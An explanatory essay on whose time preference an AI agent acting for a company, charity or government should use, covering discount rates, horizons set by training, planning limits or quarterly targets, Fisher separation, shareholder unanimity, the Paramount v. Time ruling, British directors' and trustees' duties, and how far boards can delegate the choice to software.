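# Whose time preference an AI agent acting for an organization should use

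## Discount rates, horizons and how an AI agent comes to have them

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal through a series of actions instead of answering a single question. Companies and public bodies use such agents to set prices, schedule repairs, trade and draft policy. Much of this work involves weighing near results against distant ones, such as a higher price this month against customers lost next year. These choices depend on the agent's time preference, which is how much less, or more, an outcome counts because it comes later. Every agent that makes such choices has a time preference in effect, even if nobody chose it, because its choices give some relative weight to early and late results. Because the agent acts for others, someone has to ask whose time preference it should use. Economists have argued over the same question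 for governments and firms, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

### Present value and a repair that pays off in ten years

The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a decision-maker marks down a later benefit or cost. At a rate r, a sum X that falls due in t years has the present value

PV = X / (1 + r)^t

which is what the future sum is worth today. The discount factor expresses the same thing as a multiplier, usually between 0 and 1, for each period of delay. With yearly periods it equals 1/(1 + r), so a rate of 3% gives a factor of about 0.971, and ten years of waiting multiply out to 0.744.

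Take an agent that runs a plant. It can spend 1 million now on a repair that will prevent a loss of 2 million in ten years. Whether the repair is worth doing depends entirely on the rate:

| Discount rate | Yearly discount factor | Present value of the 2 million loss | Repair now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.971 | 1.49 million | Yes |
| 7% | 0.935 | 1.02 million | Yes, barely |
| 12% | 0.893 | 0.64 million | No |

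The decision flips at about 7.2%, the rate at which money doubles in ten years. Nothing about the plant differs between the rows.

These are realistic rates. The British government lowered its headline rate for judging public projects from 3.5% to 3% in November 2026 (University of York, 2026). In the United States, the White House budget office reinstated its 2003 guidance for regulators in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. That guidance uses 3% for effects on consumption and 7% for effects on investment, according to *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by the environmental data group EDGI. The choice of rate matters more as the delay grows. In a table from CORE Econ's *Discounting, external effects, and the future of the planet*, a dollar due in one year is worth 99 cents today at 1% and 95 cents at 5%, while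 a dollar due in fifty years is worth 61 cents at 1% and 9 cents at 5%.

The formula applies the same factor to every year of delay, which economists call exponential discounting. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces the standard model to a five-page article that Paul Samuelson published in 1937. Samuelson combined every motive for preferring sooner to later into one number, but he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave that way. According to the 2002 review, economists adopted the model anyway because it was simple and looked like compound interest.

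A constant discount rate is time-consistent, which matters for an agent running unattended. The relative weight of two dates depends only on the gap between them, so a plan the agent judges best today will still seem best to it when the later dates arrive, provided the facts have not changed. A rate that is high for short delays and lower for long ones is not time-consistent. An agent using it could schedule a repair for next year, then put it off again when next year came.

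A discount rate gradually reduces the weight an agent gives to later consequences, while a horizon is the latest date whose consequences it takes into account at all. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on the theory of learning agents, treats both as lists of weights for future dates. With a finite horizon, every weight after some step m is zero.

Machine-learning papers also use an "effective horizon", beyond which outcomes still count. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, compute it as 1/(1 − γ), where γ (gamma) is the discount factor. At a discount rate of 7% a year, the effective horizon is about 15 years, but it takes 69 years to cover 99% of the total weight.

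### Lateness and the other reasons to discount

A discount rate usually bundles several considerations, and only one of them is about time as such. Pure time preference is the part due to lateness alone: a benefit counts for less because it is later, even if it is certain and the people who receive it are no better off than people today. The rest of the rate reflects facts, or guesses, about the world. (Frederick and colleagues reserve the words "time preference" for the pure kind and call the whole bundle "time discounting".)

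In HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance in force before the November cut, the British rate of 3.5% consisted of 0.5 points for pure time preference, 1 point for unpredictable catastrophes that could wipe out a project's benefits, and 2 points because the Treasury expected people to be richer later and so to gain less from an extra pound. A later section covers the Ramsey rule, the formula behind this sum. In the same guidance, the Treasury discounted health effects at only 1.5%, reasoning that a year of life does not lose value as incomes rise. So it could discount two benefits arriving on the same day at different rates without being more impatient for one than the other.

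Opportunity cost, what the money could earn elsewhere, is a separate reason to discount. If the plant's owners have another project of similar risk that returns 12% a year, their 1 million grows to 3.1 million in ten years, so they could pay for the 2 million loss and keep the difference. A company that turns down the repair on these grounds may have no pure time preference. Companies build this reasoning into a hurdle rate, the minimum return they demand before approving an investment. For governments, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), the study that preceded the British cut, recommends deriving the rate from social welfare rather than from the returns open to private investors, and using those returns as a check.

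An agent can most easily go wrong in handling risk, because it can adjust either the discount rate or the expected loss. Suppose the plant has a 4% chance each year of closing, in which case the loss never happens. An agent that discounts at 3% and multiplies the loss by the chance that the plant is still open values the loss at 0.99 million and declines the repair. An agent that leaves the loss unadjusted but discounts at 7.3% gets the same answer. Freeman and Groom point out that any adjustment to the rate has an equivalent adjustment to the expected benefits. Either adjustment is legitimate, but an agent that makes both counts the risk twice.

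The same arithmetic makes it hard to infer an agent's patience from its choices. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026), which compares economics, biology and machine learning, shows that a reward that grows more slowly has the same effect on behaviour as a higher discount rate. Someone who saw only that the agent refused the repair could not tell whether it had a high discount rate or a pessimistic forecast for the plant.

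A real discount rate, like the one in the Treasury's method, excludes inflation, which is why the 2 million in the example is in today's prices. If an agent applied a real rate of 3% to a cash figure for ten years from now that included inflation, it would overstate the loss.

### A discount factor set in training

An agent can acquire a time preference by four routes, and an organization may have chosen none of them. The most explicit is reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program acts, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high total. The total is

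G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

with R₁ the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ the discount factor per step.

Samiei and colleagues give a small example in which an agent can take a reward of 10 at once or head for a jackpot of 200 several steps away. With a discount factor γ of 0.4, the jackpot is worth 5.12, so the best policy is to take the 10. Raising γ to 0.5 makes the jackpot worth 12.5, and the best policy is then to go for it.

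In their other, less obvious example, an agent chooses between an immediate reward of 10 and a path that brings a reward of 50 followed by a loss of 50. Very impatient and very patient agents both take the 10. With γ between roughly 0.3 and 0.7, the agent pursues the 50 because it discounts the later loss more than the gain. Making an agent somewhat more patient can therefore make its decisions worse, if it now gives a gain enough weight to pursue it but still gives too little weight to the loss that follows.

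People who set γ often aren't thinking about time preference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the mathematical advantages of a factor below 1: the discounted sum of an endless series of bounded rewards stays finite, and standard methods are guaranteed to converge on an answer. Tannira and Bettencourt describe agents with such a factor as "made impatient by design", through a number the field treats mostly as a computational convenience.

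The discount factor γ is also easy to misread because it applies per step. If a step is a year, γ = 0.99 amounts to a discount rate of about 1% a year, and the agent makes the repair. If a step is a day, the same γ reduces a payoff one year away to less than 3% of its value, and a loss ten years away counts for almost nothing.

The usual setting is different for agents built on language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1, often with a single reward at the end of the episode (one complete attempt at a task). Training therefore does not favour early results over late ones within an episode. Results after the episode don't affect training unless the reward was designed to include them.

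Researchers who have tried lower values of γ find that they shorten the work. *GEM* (2025) describes a small model trained to guess a number between 1 and 50. With a lower γ, it learned to finish in fewer turns, approaching the best possible strategy of halving the range each time. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes on harder jobs across simulated phone and web applications. Setting γ to 0.95 instead of 1 made the runs shorter, but the agents failed more of the hard tasks, and the models trained without discounting did better at every size.

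In these experiments, the discount applied over turns of work, which have no fixed length in calendar time. An agent can write a ten-year maintenance plan in a single turn, so neither result is evidence of how agents discount over years.

### A limit on planning

An agent may also ignore the distant future because it does not compute that far. Looking ahead takes time and money, so an agent typically examines the consequences of its options for only a limited number of steps. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) analyses a planner that looks k steps ahead and treats all later rewards as zero. In the worst case, where the decisive reward comes just past that limit, the shortfall in reward grows in proportion to H/(k + 1), where H is the length of the whole task. Doubling the length of the task without looking further ahead therefore doubles the worst-case shortfall.

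*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports a milder version from a simulated labour market, where agents could bid for work or spend the time on training that would pay off later. Agents that reasoned one period ahead bid too often and trained too little. In the repair example, an agent that simulates the plant for five years finds a cost of 1 million and no benefit, so it would decline the repair even if its discount rate were zero.

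### Metrics, deadlines and the quarterly target

A business manager is most likely to set an agent's horizon by writing instructions. An agent's mandate, the written goals, limits and permissions that an organization gives it, names something to maximize and often a date. *CEO-Bench* (2026), a test in which language models run a simulated company, tells them to maximize the cash balance over a fixed period, 500 days in the main version and 50 in a shortened one. The instruction contains no discount rate, but the metric and the end date determine how much future outcomes count, as a discount rate would. Cash on the last day counts in full, while the state of the company after that counts only so far as it has already affected cash.

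A quarterly target has the same form. If the plant agent's goal is to maximize profit for the quarter, every day up to the quarter's end has a weight of 1 and every later day has a weight of 0. The repair scores minus 1 million and doing nothing scores zero.

The quarterly target is harsher than any ordinary discount rate. At 12% the agent would decline the repair as described, but it would accept if the threatened loss were above 3.1 million. Under the quarterly target it would decline however large the loss, as long as the loss fell after the cut-off. The same thing happens the next quarter, because the new target again includes the cost of the repair and excludes the benefit. This continues for 39 quarters, until the one in which the loss arrives, when it may be too late to repair anything. The solution is to make the quarter's results reflect the later loss, for instance through a charge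 against profit for postponed maintenance.

### A disposition left by training

When its instructions don't mention time, a language model still chooses between earlier and later options, based on whatever preferences it acquired in training. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found these preferences unstable across contexts and concluded that people should set them explicitly instead of relying on training. Prompts can change the preferences of at least some models. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) used future-oriented prompts to get models built for step-by-step reasoning to choose later options.

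All four influences can act on one agent at once, and the shortest cut-off tends to override the rest. A board may instruct its agent to discount at 3%, but this does not strengthen the case for the repair if the planner stops at year five or the agent's scoring ends with the quarter. One therefore has to ask an organization what its agent can foresee and when the agent's performance is measured, as well as what rate it uses.

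### Whose time preference it could be

A principal is a person or body on whose behalf an agent acts, and the plant agent has several candidates, who can want different things from the same repair. If a company owns the plant, the candidates are the shareholders, the board that answers to them, and the manager who writes the agent's instructions and may have left long before year ten. If the state owns it, they are a minister and, ultimately, the citizens. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), which is British government guidance, treats the social value of a proposal as concerning the whole population that the government serves, not only the government itself or taxpayers.

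There are five views on whose time preference the agent should follow. The first is that it should follow the owners', using market interest rates to estimate what waiting costs them. The second is that whoever holds authority in the organization, such as the board or the minister, should set the rate for the agent to apply. The third, which is more demanding, is that the public should set it, including people not yet born, since they too live with the results. The fourth is that the time preferences of everyone the agent serves should be combined into a single rule. The fifth is that the agent should work to a deliberately short horizon whoever its principals are, in which case a person would have to decide about the repair.

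## The view that the owners' time preference should count, through market interest rates

Defenders of this view argue that the agent should use the owners' time preference because it spends their money. When shareholders pay for a repair now and benefit in ten years, they are the ones who wait, so the agent should weigh the delay as they would. But shareholders' time preferences differ. One may want cash for a house this year while another is saving for grandchildren, and a listed company may have thousands of each, with new ones arriving every day. Defenders answer that the agent can ignore these differences and use only the market interest rate, because each owner can borrow or lend to suit their own preferences.

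The argument goes back to Fisher's *The Theory of Interest* (1930). Economists call it the separation theorem because it separates the choice of projects from the choice of when to spend the proceeds.

### Two owners and one repair

In the earlier example, a plant needs a repair that costs 1 million now and prevents a loss of 2 million in ten years. Suppose two people own the plant equally. The impatient owner wants at least 15% a year for waiting, while the patient owner would accept 1%. Both can borrow or lend any amount at 5%. Each would have to put 500,000 into the repair and would be 1 million better off in year ten.

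The repair returns about 7.2% a year, so the impatient owner would refuse it if he had to wait for the money. But he can borrow 614,000 at 5% against the 1 million he will gain, pay his 500,000 toward the repair and spend the remaining 114,000 now. After ten years his debt has grown to 1 million, and his share of the avoided loss pays it off, so he gives up nothing later.

The patient owner does not need a loan. If the plant skips the repair, she lends her 500,000 at 5% and has 814,000 in year ten. With the repair, she has 1 million. Her gain of 186,000 in year ten is worth 114,000 today at 5%, the same amount the impatient owner gained. Together they gain 228,000, which is the repair's net present value (the present value of its benefits minus its cost).

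The two owners also agree on what to turn down. Suppose an upgrade costs 1 million and saves 1.4 million in ten years, a return of about 3.4% a year. The patient owner asks only 1% a year for waiting, but she would still turn it down, because her 500,000 would grow to 700,000 in the upgrade and to 814,000 in a loan at 5%. The impatient owner would turn it down too, because he could borrow only 430,000 against his 700,000, which would not cover his share of the cost.

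The same reasoning works for any project. An agent that accepts every project with a positive net present value at 5%, and no others, does what both owners want without learning that one of them is impatient. Smith (1996), in *Fisher Separation and Project Valuation in Partially Complete Markets*, draws this conclusion for human managers, who "need not know anything about the preferences of the investors".

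Fisher's own example was a landowner with three possible uses for a piece of land. A mine would bring in 2,000 in the first year and 200 less each year until it ran out. A farm would bring in 450 a year for ever. A forest would bring in nothing for two years, then rising sums, and 500 a year from the fifth year on. The best use depends on the interest rate:

| Use of the land | Present value at 5% | At 4.5% | At 4% |
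|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 9,110 | 9,280 | 9,450 |
| Farming | 9,000 | 10,000 | 11,250 |
| Forestry | 8,820 | 9,920 | 11,300 |

At 5%, even an owner who wants a steady income should choose the mine. By lending out part of the early receipts, the owner can receive 455.50 a year for ever, compared with 450 from the farm.

The owners' time preferences still count in this theory. People borrow or lend until the rate at which they would trade this year's money for next year's equals the market interest rate. The impatient owner becomes less eager for cash as his debts grow, and the patient owner becomes less eager to save as her savings grow. Once both have borrowed or lent as much as they like, each is willing to trade this year's money for next year's at 5%, so the market rate is also their time preference at the margin.

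### What the argument assumes

Fisher explicitly assumed that people foresee the future perfectly, that they can borrow and lend without limit at one rate, and that nobody trades enough to move that rate. He called the assumption of free borrowing "a violent one". An owner whose only wealth is young forest, and who cannot mortgage it, may have to give up some of the land to get food, however high its present value.

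The theorem still holds under uncertainty if markets are complete, meaning that owners can offset every risk in a project by trading existing securities. The agent then values a project at the price of a portfolio that would pay the same amounts in the same circumstances. Smith considers complete markets a strong assumption. An oil company can protect itself against a fall in the oil price with futures contracts, but it cannot buy a security that offsets the cost of drilling a particular well.

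For such mixed cases he proves a partial version of the theorem, which requires investors to have a utility function that is exponential and adds up over time. The best plan then depends on their attitude to risk and their beliefs about the risks they cannot trade away, but not on their time preferences. An agent working for such investors would have to ask them how much risk they accept, but could still use market interest rates to weigh earlier payoffs against later ones.

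Hart's *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies* (1979) extended the argument to incomplete markets more generally. If each firm is negligible relative to the economy, its shareholders want it to maximize the net market value of its shares. They may still disagree about how an agent acting for the firm should do so.

In *Shareholder Unanimity*, Zierhut and Hara (2025) surveyed fifty years of this literature and traced such disagreements to missing prices. Shareholders agree on the value of any payoff they can reproduce with existing securities. Other payoffs have no market price, so shareholders value them differently, and an instruction to maximize profit then has no definite meaning.

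### Owners who cannot borrow freely

Most people pay more to borrow than they earn on savings. Suppose the impatient owner pays 9% on a loan and the patient owner earns 3% on her savings. He can borrow only 422,000 today against the 1 million he will gain in ten years. That is 78,000 less than he needs for the repair, so he opposes it. The patient owner would gain 1 million from the repair but have only 672,000 if she saved the money instead, so she wants the repair, and the agent cannot satisfy both. *Investment decisions reconsidered* (Puu and Ruiz, 2008) reports that the economist Jack Hirshleifer concluded in 1958 that the present-value rule fails in this situation, because the right investment depends on when the owner wants to spend.

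A limit on borrowing also divides owners over investment. Coen-Pirani and Carceles-Poveda (2005), in *Shareholders Unanimity With Incomplete Markets*, modelled an economy in which people with uncertain wages trade shares, and shareholders decide how much of a firm's earnings to invest and how much to pay out. The model limits short sales (selling shares one does not own), which are a way of borrowing. Shareholders agree on investment if nobody has reached the limit and if doubling a firm's inputs doubles its output. Once some shareholders reach the limit, they want more investment than the rest, although people who cannot borrow might be expected to prefer larger dividends. The published version, *Shareholders' unanimity with incomplete markets* (2009), reports the same result.

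### Owners who pay to sell their shares

In the model in Caramp, Kozlowski and Teeple's *Liquidity and Investment in General Equilibrium* (2024), selling shares costs money but collecting a dividend does not. Owners who need cash therefore prefer dividends, and those about to sell want the firm to pay out more and invest less. Buyers, who mostly expect to keep their shares for a while, are more patient.

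The firm in this model weights its owners' wishes by the number of shares they hold, so its discount rate depends on how far ahead it is deciding. When it plans investments several years ahead, it uses the rate implied by its share price, which reflects the buyers' patience. But it decides today's investment on behalf of its present owners, some of whom are selling. It therefore plans to invest more later, but when that time comes, its owners again include sellers who want the cash.

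Caramp and colleagues give an example with three periods. In the first period, the firm applies a discount factor of 0.9474 between the second period and the third, equivalent to a discount rate of about 5.6%. When the second period arrives, the factor has fallen to 0.9335, a rate of about 7.1%. In the first period, the firm would therefore approve a second-period investment returning 6.5%, then cancel it when the money was due.

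This is present bias: extra weight on the immediate present that produces reversals as dates draw near. The individual owners in the model do not have it. In the full version of the model, the firm's weights on this year and the years after it are

1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

where δ is the yearly discount factor implied by the share price and β is a further markdown on everything after the present. Without selling costs β equals 1, and the firm discounts consistently. It falls below 1 when present owners face higher selling costs, on average, than buyers expect to face.

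A small cost can have a large effect. The authors set the selling cost so that shares had to return about 0.3 percentage points a year more than bonds, and the economy ended up with 10% less capital than it would have with complete markets. If firms could commit themselves to their investment plans, selling costs would barely affect capital. These figures come from a calibrated model. In data on actual companies, the authors found that those whose shares are costlier to trade use higher discount rates, which fits the model but does not prove it. (A later section looks at why companies' hurdle rates exceed their cost of capital.)

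An AI agent could provide the missing commitment if the owners fixed its discount rate and left it to carry out the plan, but it would reproduce the bias if each year's shareholders gave it new instructions.

### Successive owners and a mispriced share

A firm can become inconsistent even when its owners agree with one another at every point in time. Hellwig's June 2026 working paper, *The Inefficient Markets Hypothesis*, shows how this happens in a model where every shareholder is rational and looks ahead, and no manager pursues private aims.

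The model has four stages:

1. The initial shareholders invest capital in a firm.
2. News about the firm's prospects arrives. The initial shareholders sell the firm to a new group, the final shareholders, or close it if nobody will pay a positive price.
3. The final shareholders hire workers.
4. The final shareholders collect what the firm earns after wages.

The initial shareholders want a high selling price, and the final shareholders want high earnings. Under the efficient markets hypothesis, the share price equals expected earnings given the available information, so the two aims coincide. The initial shareholders then invest the amount that maximizes total surplus, which is expected earnings minus the cost of the investment. They never close a firm that is worth running, and the final shareholders hire as the initial shareholders would have wanted. The firm therefore behaves as if it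 had a single owner with a consistent plan.

Theorem 1 covers the case where the price differs from expected earnings. Both groups of shareholders could then do better under some other plan, unless the outcome happens to match the initial shareholders' ideal plan or to maximize total surplus.

Hellwig's proof uses what he calls a "gift exchange". The initial shareholders move their investment a small step towards the efficient level. This barely reduces their payoff, because they start from the choice that is best for them, but it brings the final shareholders a real gain. In return, the final shareholders adjust their hiring slightly in the direction that raises the share price, which barely reduces their own payoff and benefits the initial shareholders when they sell. Both groups end up better off. A firm pursuing any objective that gave weight to both groups' payoffs would already have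 made these changes, so no such objective can explain what the firm does.

The groups cannot strike this bargain in practice, because the final shareholders can hire as they like once they own the firm. The harm is easiest to see when a firm closes. Suppose that after bad news a firm can still expect revenue of 100 and wages of 70, leaving earnings of 30. In Hellwig's account, share prices overreact to news because they give traders' information more weight than its accuracy justifies. If the price reflects expected revenue of only 65, the firm appears headed for a loss of 5, so nobody will buy it and the initial shareholders close it.

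Under the model's production function, the buyers could save this firm by promising to hire about three-quarters fewer workers. Expected revenue would fall to about 37 and wages to about 17, leaving the buyers an expected 20. The firm would sell for about 7, and both groups would do better than if it closed. But once the buyers owned the firm, they could expect to earn 30 by hiring the full workforce, so nobody believes the promise and the firm closes.

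The theorem shows that this kind of conflict almost always exists when shares are mispriced, but it may be small. It disappears as prices approach fundamental value, and it can become very large where wages take up most of a firm's revenue. It can arise even when all owners are equally patient. Differences in patience create a separate inconsistency, which a later section on combining time preferences explains.

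"Maximize shareholder value" is therefore an ambiguous instruction for an agent. It could mean raising the share price or raising the present value of future earnings, and when shares are mispriced the two goals can require different decisions about investment, hiring and closure. The owners could remove the inconsistency by holding the agent to the initial shareholders' plan. But Hellwig finds that when all firms give initial shareholders this kind of control, it can distort hiring so much that everyone is worse off. Commitment, which helps in the model of Caramp and colleagues, can do harm in Hellwig's, depending on whose plan the agent follows.

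### Organizations without a share price

A shareholder who plans to sell in year five can still favour a repair that pays off in year ten, because the buyer will pay more for the shares if they expect the saving. Members of a cooperative, a business owned by its customers, suppliers or workers, often cannot sell their stakes this way, so they may give no weight to returns that arrive after they leave. Economists call this the horizon problem. *Investment Constraints in Agricultural Cooperatives* reports evidence that it affects whether members of farm cooperatives want to invest in processing technology. Dow (2018), in *The Labor-Managed Firm in the Long Run*, argues that worker-run firms have the problem only under certain conditions.

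A cooperative can deal with the horizon problem by paying departing members for their share of its investments. *The Horizon Problem Reconsidered* (Olesen, 2005) finds that full payment would solve the problem, but that the majority of members will set the payment to their own advantage, and the cooperative will then invest too much. An agent could instead calculate the payment as the present value of the member's share at a market rate. Members could check this figure, though they could still dispute the forecast behind it.

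A charity has no owners, but it can usually save and sometimes borrow, so part of the separation argument applies. Suppose the fuel savings from a new boiler, discounted at the market rate, are worth more than the boiler's price. The charity should buy it whatever its time preference, because it can move the gain to any year it likes. An agent can make that decision using the market rate alone.

The market rate does not determine whether an agent acting for a charity should feed more people this year or in ten years. Shareholders can each decide when to spend their own money, but the people a charity helps cannot borrow against help they will receive in ten years, so someone has to choose for them.

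A ministry can use market rates in the same way to decide on its own boilers and vehicles. The rates are less useful when the benefit is health or safety, because nobody can sell a future year of good health and spend the money today. Fisher also pointed out that society as a whole cannot shift its income between years by borrowing and lending, because it has no one outside it to trade with. This limit applies to all countries together, although a single country can borrow from another. The separation argument is therefore weakest for decisions that affect everyone, such as those on climate policy.

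### The market rate as the least arbitrary default

Defenders of the view can accept all these objections and still recommend the market rate as a default. The agent has to use some rate, and any other would depend on someone's opinion about how patient to be, perhaps the opinion of a manager whose bonus depends on the rate chosen. Anyone can look up a market rate and check that the agent used it. Even in imperfect markets, the market rate reflects the opportunity cost of the money spent.

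They can also answer Hellwig that his theorem concerns firms in which each group of shareholders pursues its own payoff, whereas an agent could ignore the share price and maximize the present value of expected earnings at a market rate. In his model, that plan maximizes total surplus, and no other plan would make one group better off without hurting the other. But the initial shareholders may still prefer a different plan. If the market undervalues the firm, they may want the agent to close it.

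Puu and Ruiz provide a test for owners who borrow and lend at different rates. A project is good for every owner if its value is positive at every possible sequence of borrowing and lending rates over its life, and bad for every owner if its value is negative at all of them. With rates of 3% and 9%, the 1 million repair is good for every owner if the threatened loss is above 2.37 million and bad for every owner if it is below 1.34 million. An agent could decide those cases itself and refer anything in between, including the original loss of 2 million, to its principals.

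This makes the market rate a good default for an investor-owned company whose projects both cost and return money, provided its owners can borrow or sell their shares cheaply. Choosing a rate still takes judgement, because market rates differ with the risk and length of the loan. A small difference can change the decision, as when half a percentage point made farming a better use of Fisher's land than mining. Someone in the organization has to choose the rate and keep the agent to it when some owners would prefer another.

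## The view that whoever holds authority in the organization should set it

On this view, the agent should use the time preference chosen by whoever is entitled to choose it. That is usually the board in a company, the minister in a government department, and the trustees in a charity. The view is procedural, since it determines who may choose between 3% and 12% but not which is better. If two companies owned identical plants and one board chose 3% while the other chose 12%, one agent would be right to make the repair in the earlier example and the other would be right to decline it.

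Defenders can point out that the market rate fails when owners who cannot borrow cheaply disagree about investment, or when successive owners want different plans for the same firm. In those cases a board can hear the forecasts and decide, and the shareholders can replace the board if they dislike the result. Defenders can add that choosing a horizon is partly a business judgement. How far ahead to plan for a plant depends on how long its product will sell and what its competitors will build, and directors have to judge those things anyway.

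### The takeover bid for Time

The best-known legal statement of this view is *Paramount Communications, Inc. v. Time Inc.* (1989), decided by the Supreme Court of Delaware, the state whose law governs many of the largest American companies.

Time published magazines and owned cable television businesses, including HBO. Its executives began considering a move into entertainment in 1983 and 1984. In July 1988 the board approved the expansion in principle and judged Warner, a film and music company, the best partner. The two boards agreed in March 1989 to merge through an exchange of shares. Because Time would issue new shares, stock exchange rules required its shareholders to vote, and the company scheduled the vote for June 23.

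On June 7 Paramount, another film company, offered $175 in cash for every Time share. The shares had been trading at $126 and reached $170 the next day. Time's advisers told the board that the company would fetch materially more than $175 in an auction, and the board rejected the offer. Some directors also feared that shareholders would not understand the long-term benefits of the Warner merger and that the large institutional investors would take the cash. On June 16 the board changed the deal so that Time would buy Warner outright for $70 a share, taking on $7 billion to $10 billion of debt. A purchase in this form did not need a vote of Time's shareholders. A week later Paramount raised its bid to $200, and the board rejected that too.

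Paramount and a group of Time shareholders asked the courts to stop the purchase. The shareholders argued that the board had in effect put Time up for sale and so had to get them the best immediate price. The trial court refused, and the supreme court upheld that decision on July 24. The court explained that Delaware law gives the management of a company to the directors its stockholders elect. It said that a director's duty "includes the selection of a time frame for achievement of corporate goals" and that this duty "may not be delegated to the stockholders".

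The court also declined to compare Paramount's cash offer with the discounted value of what a share in the combined company might later be worth. Leaving dividends aside, a shareholder who discounted at 5% would need a price of $255 in five years to match $200 now, and one who discounted at 12% would need $352. A judge making the comparison would have had to pick a rate, and the choice could have decided the case. The court left that judgement to the directors. It also accepted that directors may conclude that the market price of the shares differs from their true value, so a Delaware board does not have to judge its plans by the share price.

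The court said it was unwise to put much emphasis on long-term against short-term strategy, although people sometimes read the case as a victory for long-term management. Directors have to do what is best for the company "without regard to a fixed investment horizon". Ross (2016), a lawyer at Covington & Burling writing about boards under pressure from shareholders, explains that this allows a board to favour quick profits and pay them out, reinvest nearly everything, or mix the two. The board must be able to justify its choice as one logical way of advancing the company's objectives. A board that told its AI agent to maximize cash over the next year could therefore be within its rights.

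The board's freedom has limits. Directors need not give up a considered plan for a quick gain "unless there is clearly no basis to sustain the corporate strategy". When they defend the company against a bid, they need reasonable grounds for seeing a threat, and their defence must be proportionate. If they put the company up for sale, or respond to a bid by breaking up the company, they must seek the best immediate price for the shareholders, so their horizon ends at the sale. Somebody would then have to tell an agent working to a ten-year plan that the plan no longer applied.

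### British directors and trustees

British law requires company directors to consider the long term. Under *Companies Act 2006, Section 172* (2006), directors must act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, who in most companies are the shareholders. In doing so, they must "have regard" to a list of matters, the first of which is "the likely consequences of any decision in the long term". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, promoting a long-term investment culture was one of the government's main aims in introducing the Act.

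The duty is weaker than it may sound. According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006), directors decide in good faith what counts as success, and the courts will not decide business strategy for them. Directors must do more than pay lip service to the list, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give a consequence in year ten. A board that examined the plant repair carefully and rejected it at 12% would still have had regard to the long term, unlike a board that never asked what happened after year five.

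Boards must also publish a statement of how they have considered the section 172 matters, according to a PwC guide for large listed companies. A company whose agent makes thousands of investment decisions a year could reasonably use that statement to disclose the discount rate and horizon it gave the agent.

Section 172 also covers charitable companies, and the market rate could not settle whether they should help people now or later. According to the notes, when a company exists for a purpose other than benefiting its members, as charitable companies do, its directors must act in the way they believe will best achieve that purpose, and they judge in good faith what the purpose is. So the directors decide whether to help people who are hungry this year or people who will be hungry in ten years, and the agent carries out their decision.

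Trustees have less freedom. A trustee often manages one fund for people whose interests fall at different dates, and trust law imposes a duty of impartiality between them. Suppose a fund of 1 million pays its income to a widow, who lives for another twenty years, and then passes to her children. Bonds would pay 60,000 a year and hold their value. Shares would pay 20,000 in the first year, with both the income and the value of the shares growing by 4% a year after that. At a discount rate of 6% the two investments compare as follows:

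| Investment | Present value to the widow | Present value to the children | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 688,000 | 312,000 | 1 million |
| Shares | 317,000 | 683,000 | 1 million |

An agent told to maximize present value at 6% would rank the bonds and the shares equally, although the children get more than twice as much from the shares. The trustee has to take that difference into account. Impartiality does not require equal amounts, and the trust document may favour the widow, but the trustee may not simply run the fund on her time preference or on the children's. The trustee could decide how much to hold in each kind of investment and let the agent pick the individual bonds and shares. Company directors have a milder form of the same duty, since the list in section 172, as printed in *A company's directors* (2016), ends with "the need to act fairly as between members of the company".

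### What a board can hand over to software

*Paramount* was about stockholders, so it does not directly settle whether a board may let a program set the time frame. The court reasoned that the law gives management to people whom the stockholders elect and who owe the company duties. A program owes no duties, and stockholders cannot vote it out or sue it. On that reasoning, a board has no power to let its agent pick whatever time frame seems best.

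Delegating to an agent differs from leaving a decision to a shareholder vote, because the board can correct or switch off the agent the next day but cannot easily overrule the vote. Boards already leave many decisions to human executives, whom they can also overrule. A court might therefore tolerate an agent that adjusts the horizon within limits, if the directors understand what it is doing and keep monitoring it. How well they understand it would probably matter a lot. In *Paramount*, the Supreme Court of Delaware emphasized the years of study behind Time's plan, and in a footnote it cited an earlier ruling that directors may not "abdicate" their duty on a merger by leaving the decision to the shareholders alone.

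It is safer for the board to set the time frame and for the agent to decide within it. For the plant, the board might adopt a ten-year plan and a discount rate of 5%, and the agent would then choose which repairs to make and in what order. The agent could also help the board choose, for example by working out which repairs the company would make at 3%, 7% and 12% and what each set of repairs would cost. The board would still have to choose the rate itself.

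A board can also give up this choice without noticing. A quarterly target or a limit on how far ahead the agent plans overrides the ten-year plan in the board's minutes. If no director asked about these settings, an engineer chose the company's time horizon, possibly without knowing it. This failure seems more likely than a board formally appointing a machine to decide.

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, announced that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board to help choose investments in life-science companies. VITAL had the title of director but served as an adviser. Delaware's corporation statute requires every director to be a natural person, so a program could not hold the office there.

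### Developers' rules on whose instructions count

Most organizations rent a model from a developer, which has its own rules about whom the model should obey. On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a draft of such rules for its MAI models, the Humanist AI Code of Conduct. The 37-page document is to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code takes precedence over operators' policies, which take precedence over users' preferences (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*). Operators are the organizations and individuals that build products on the model or access it through Microsoft's programming interface. Users are the people who work with those products.

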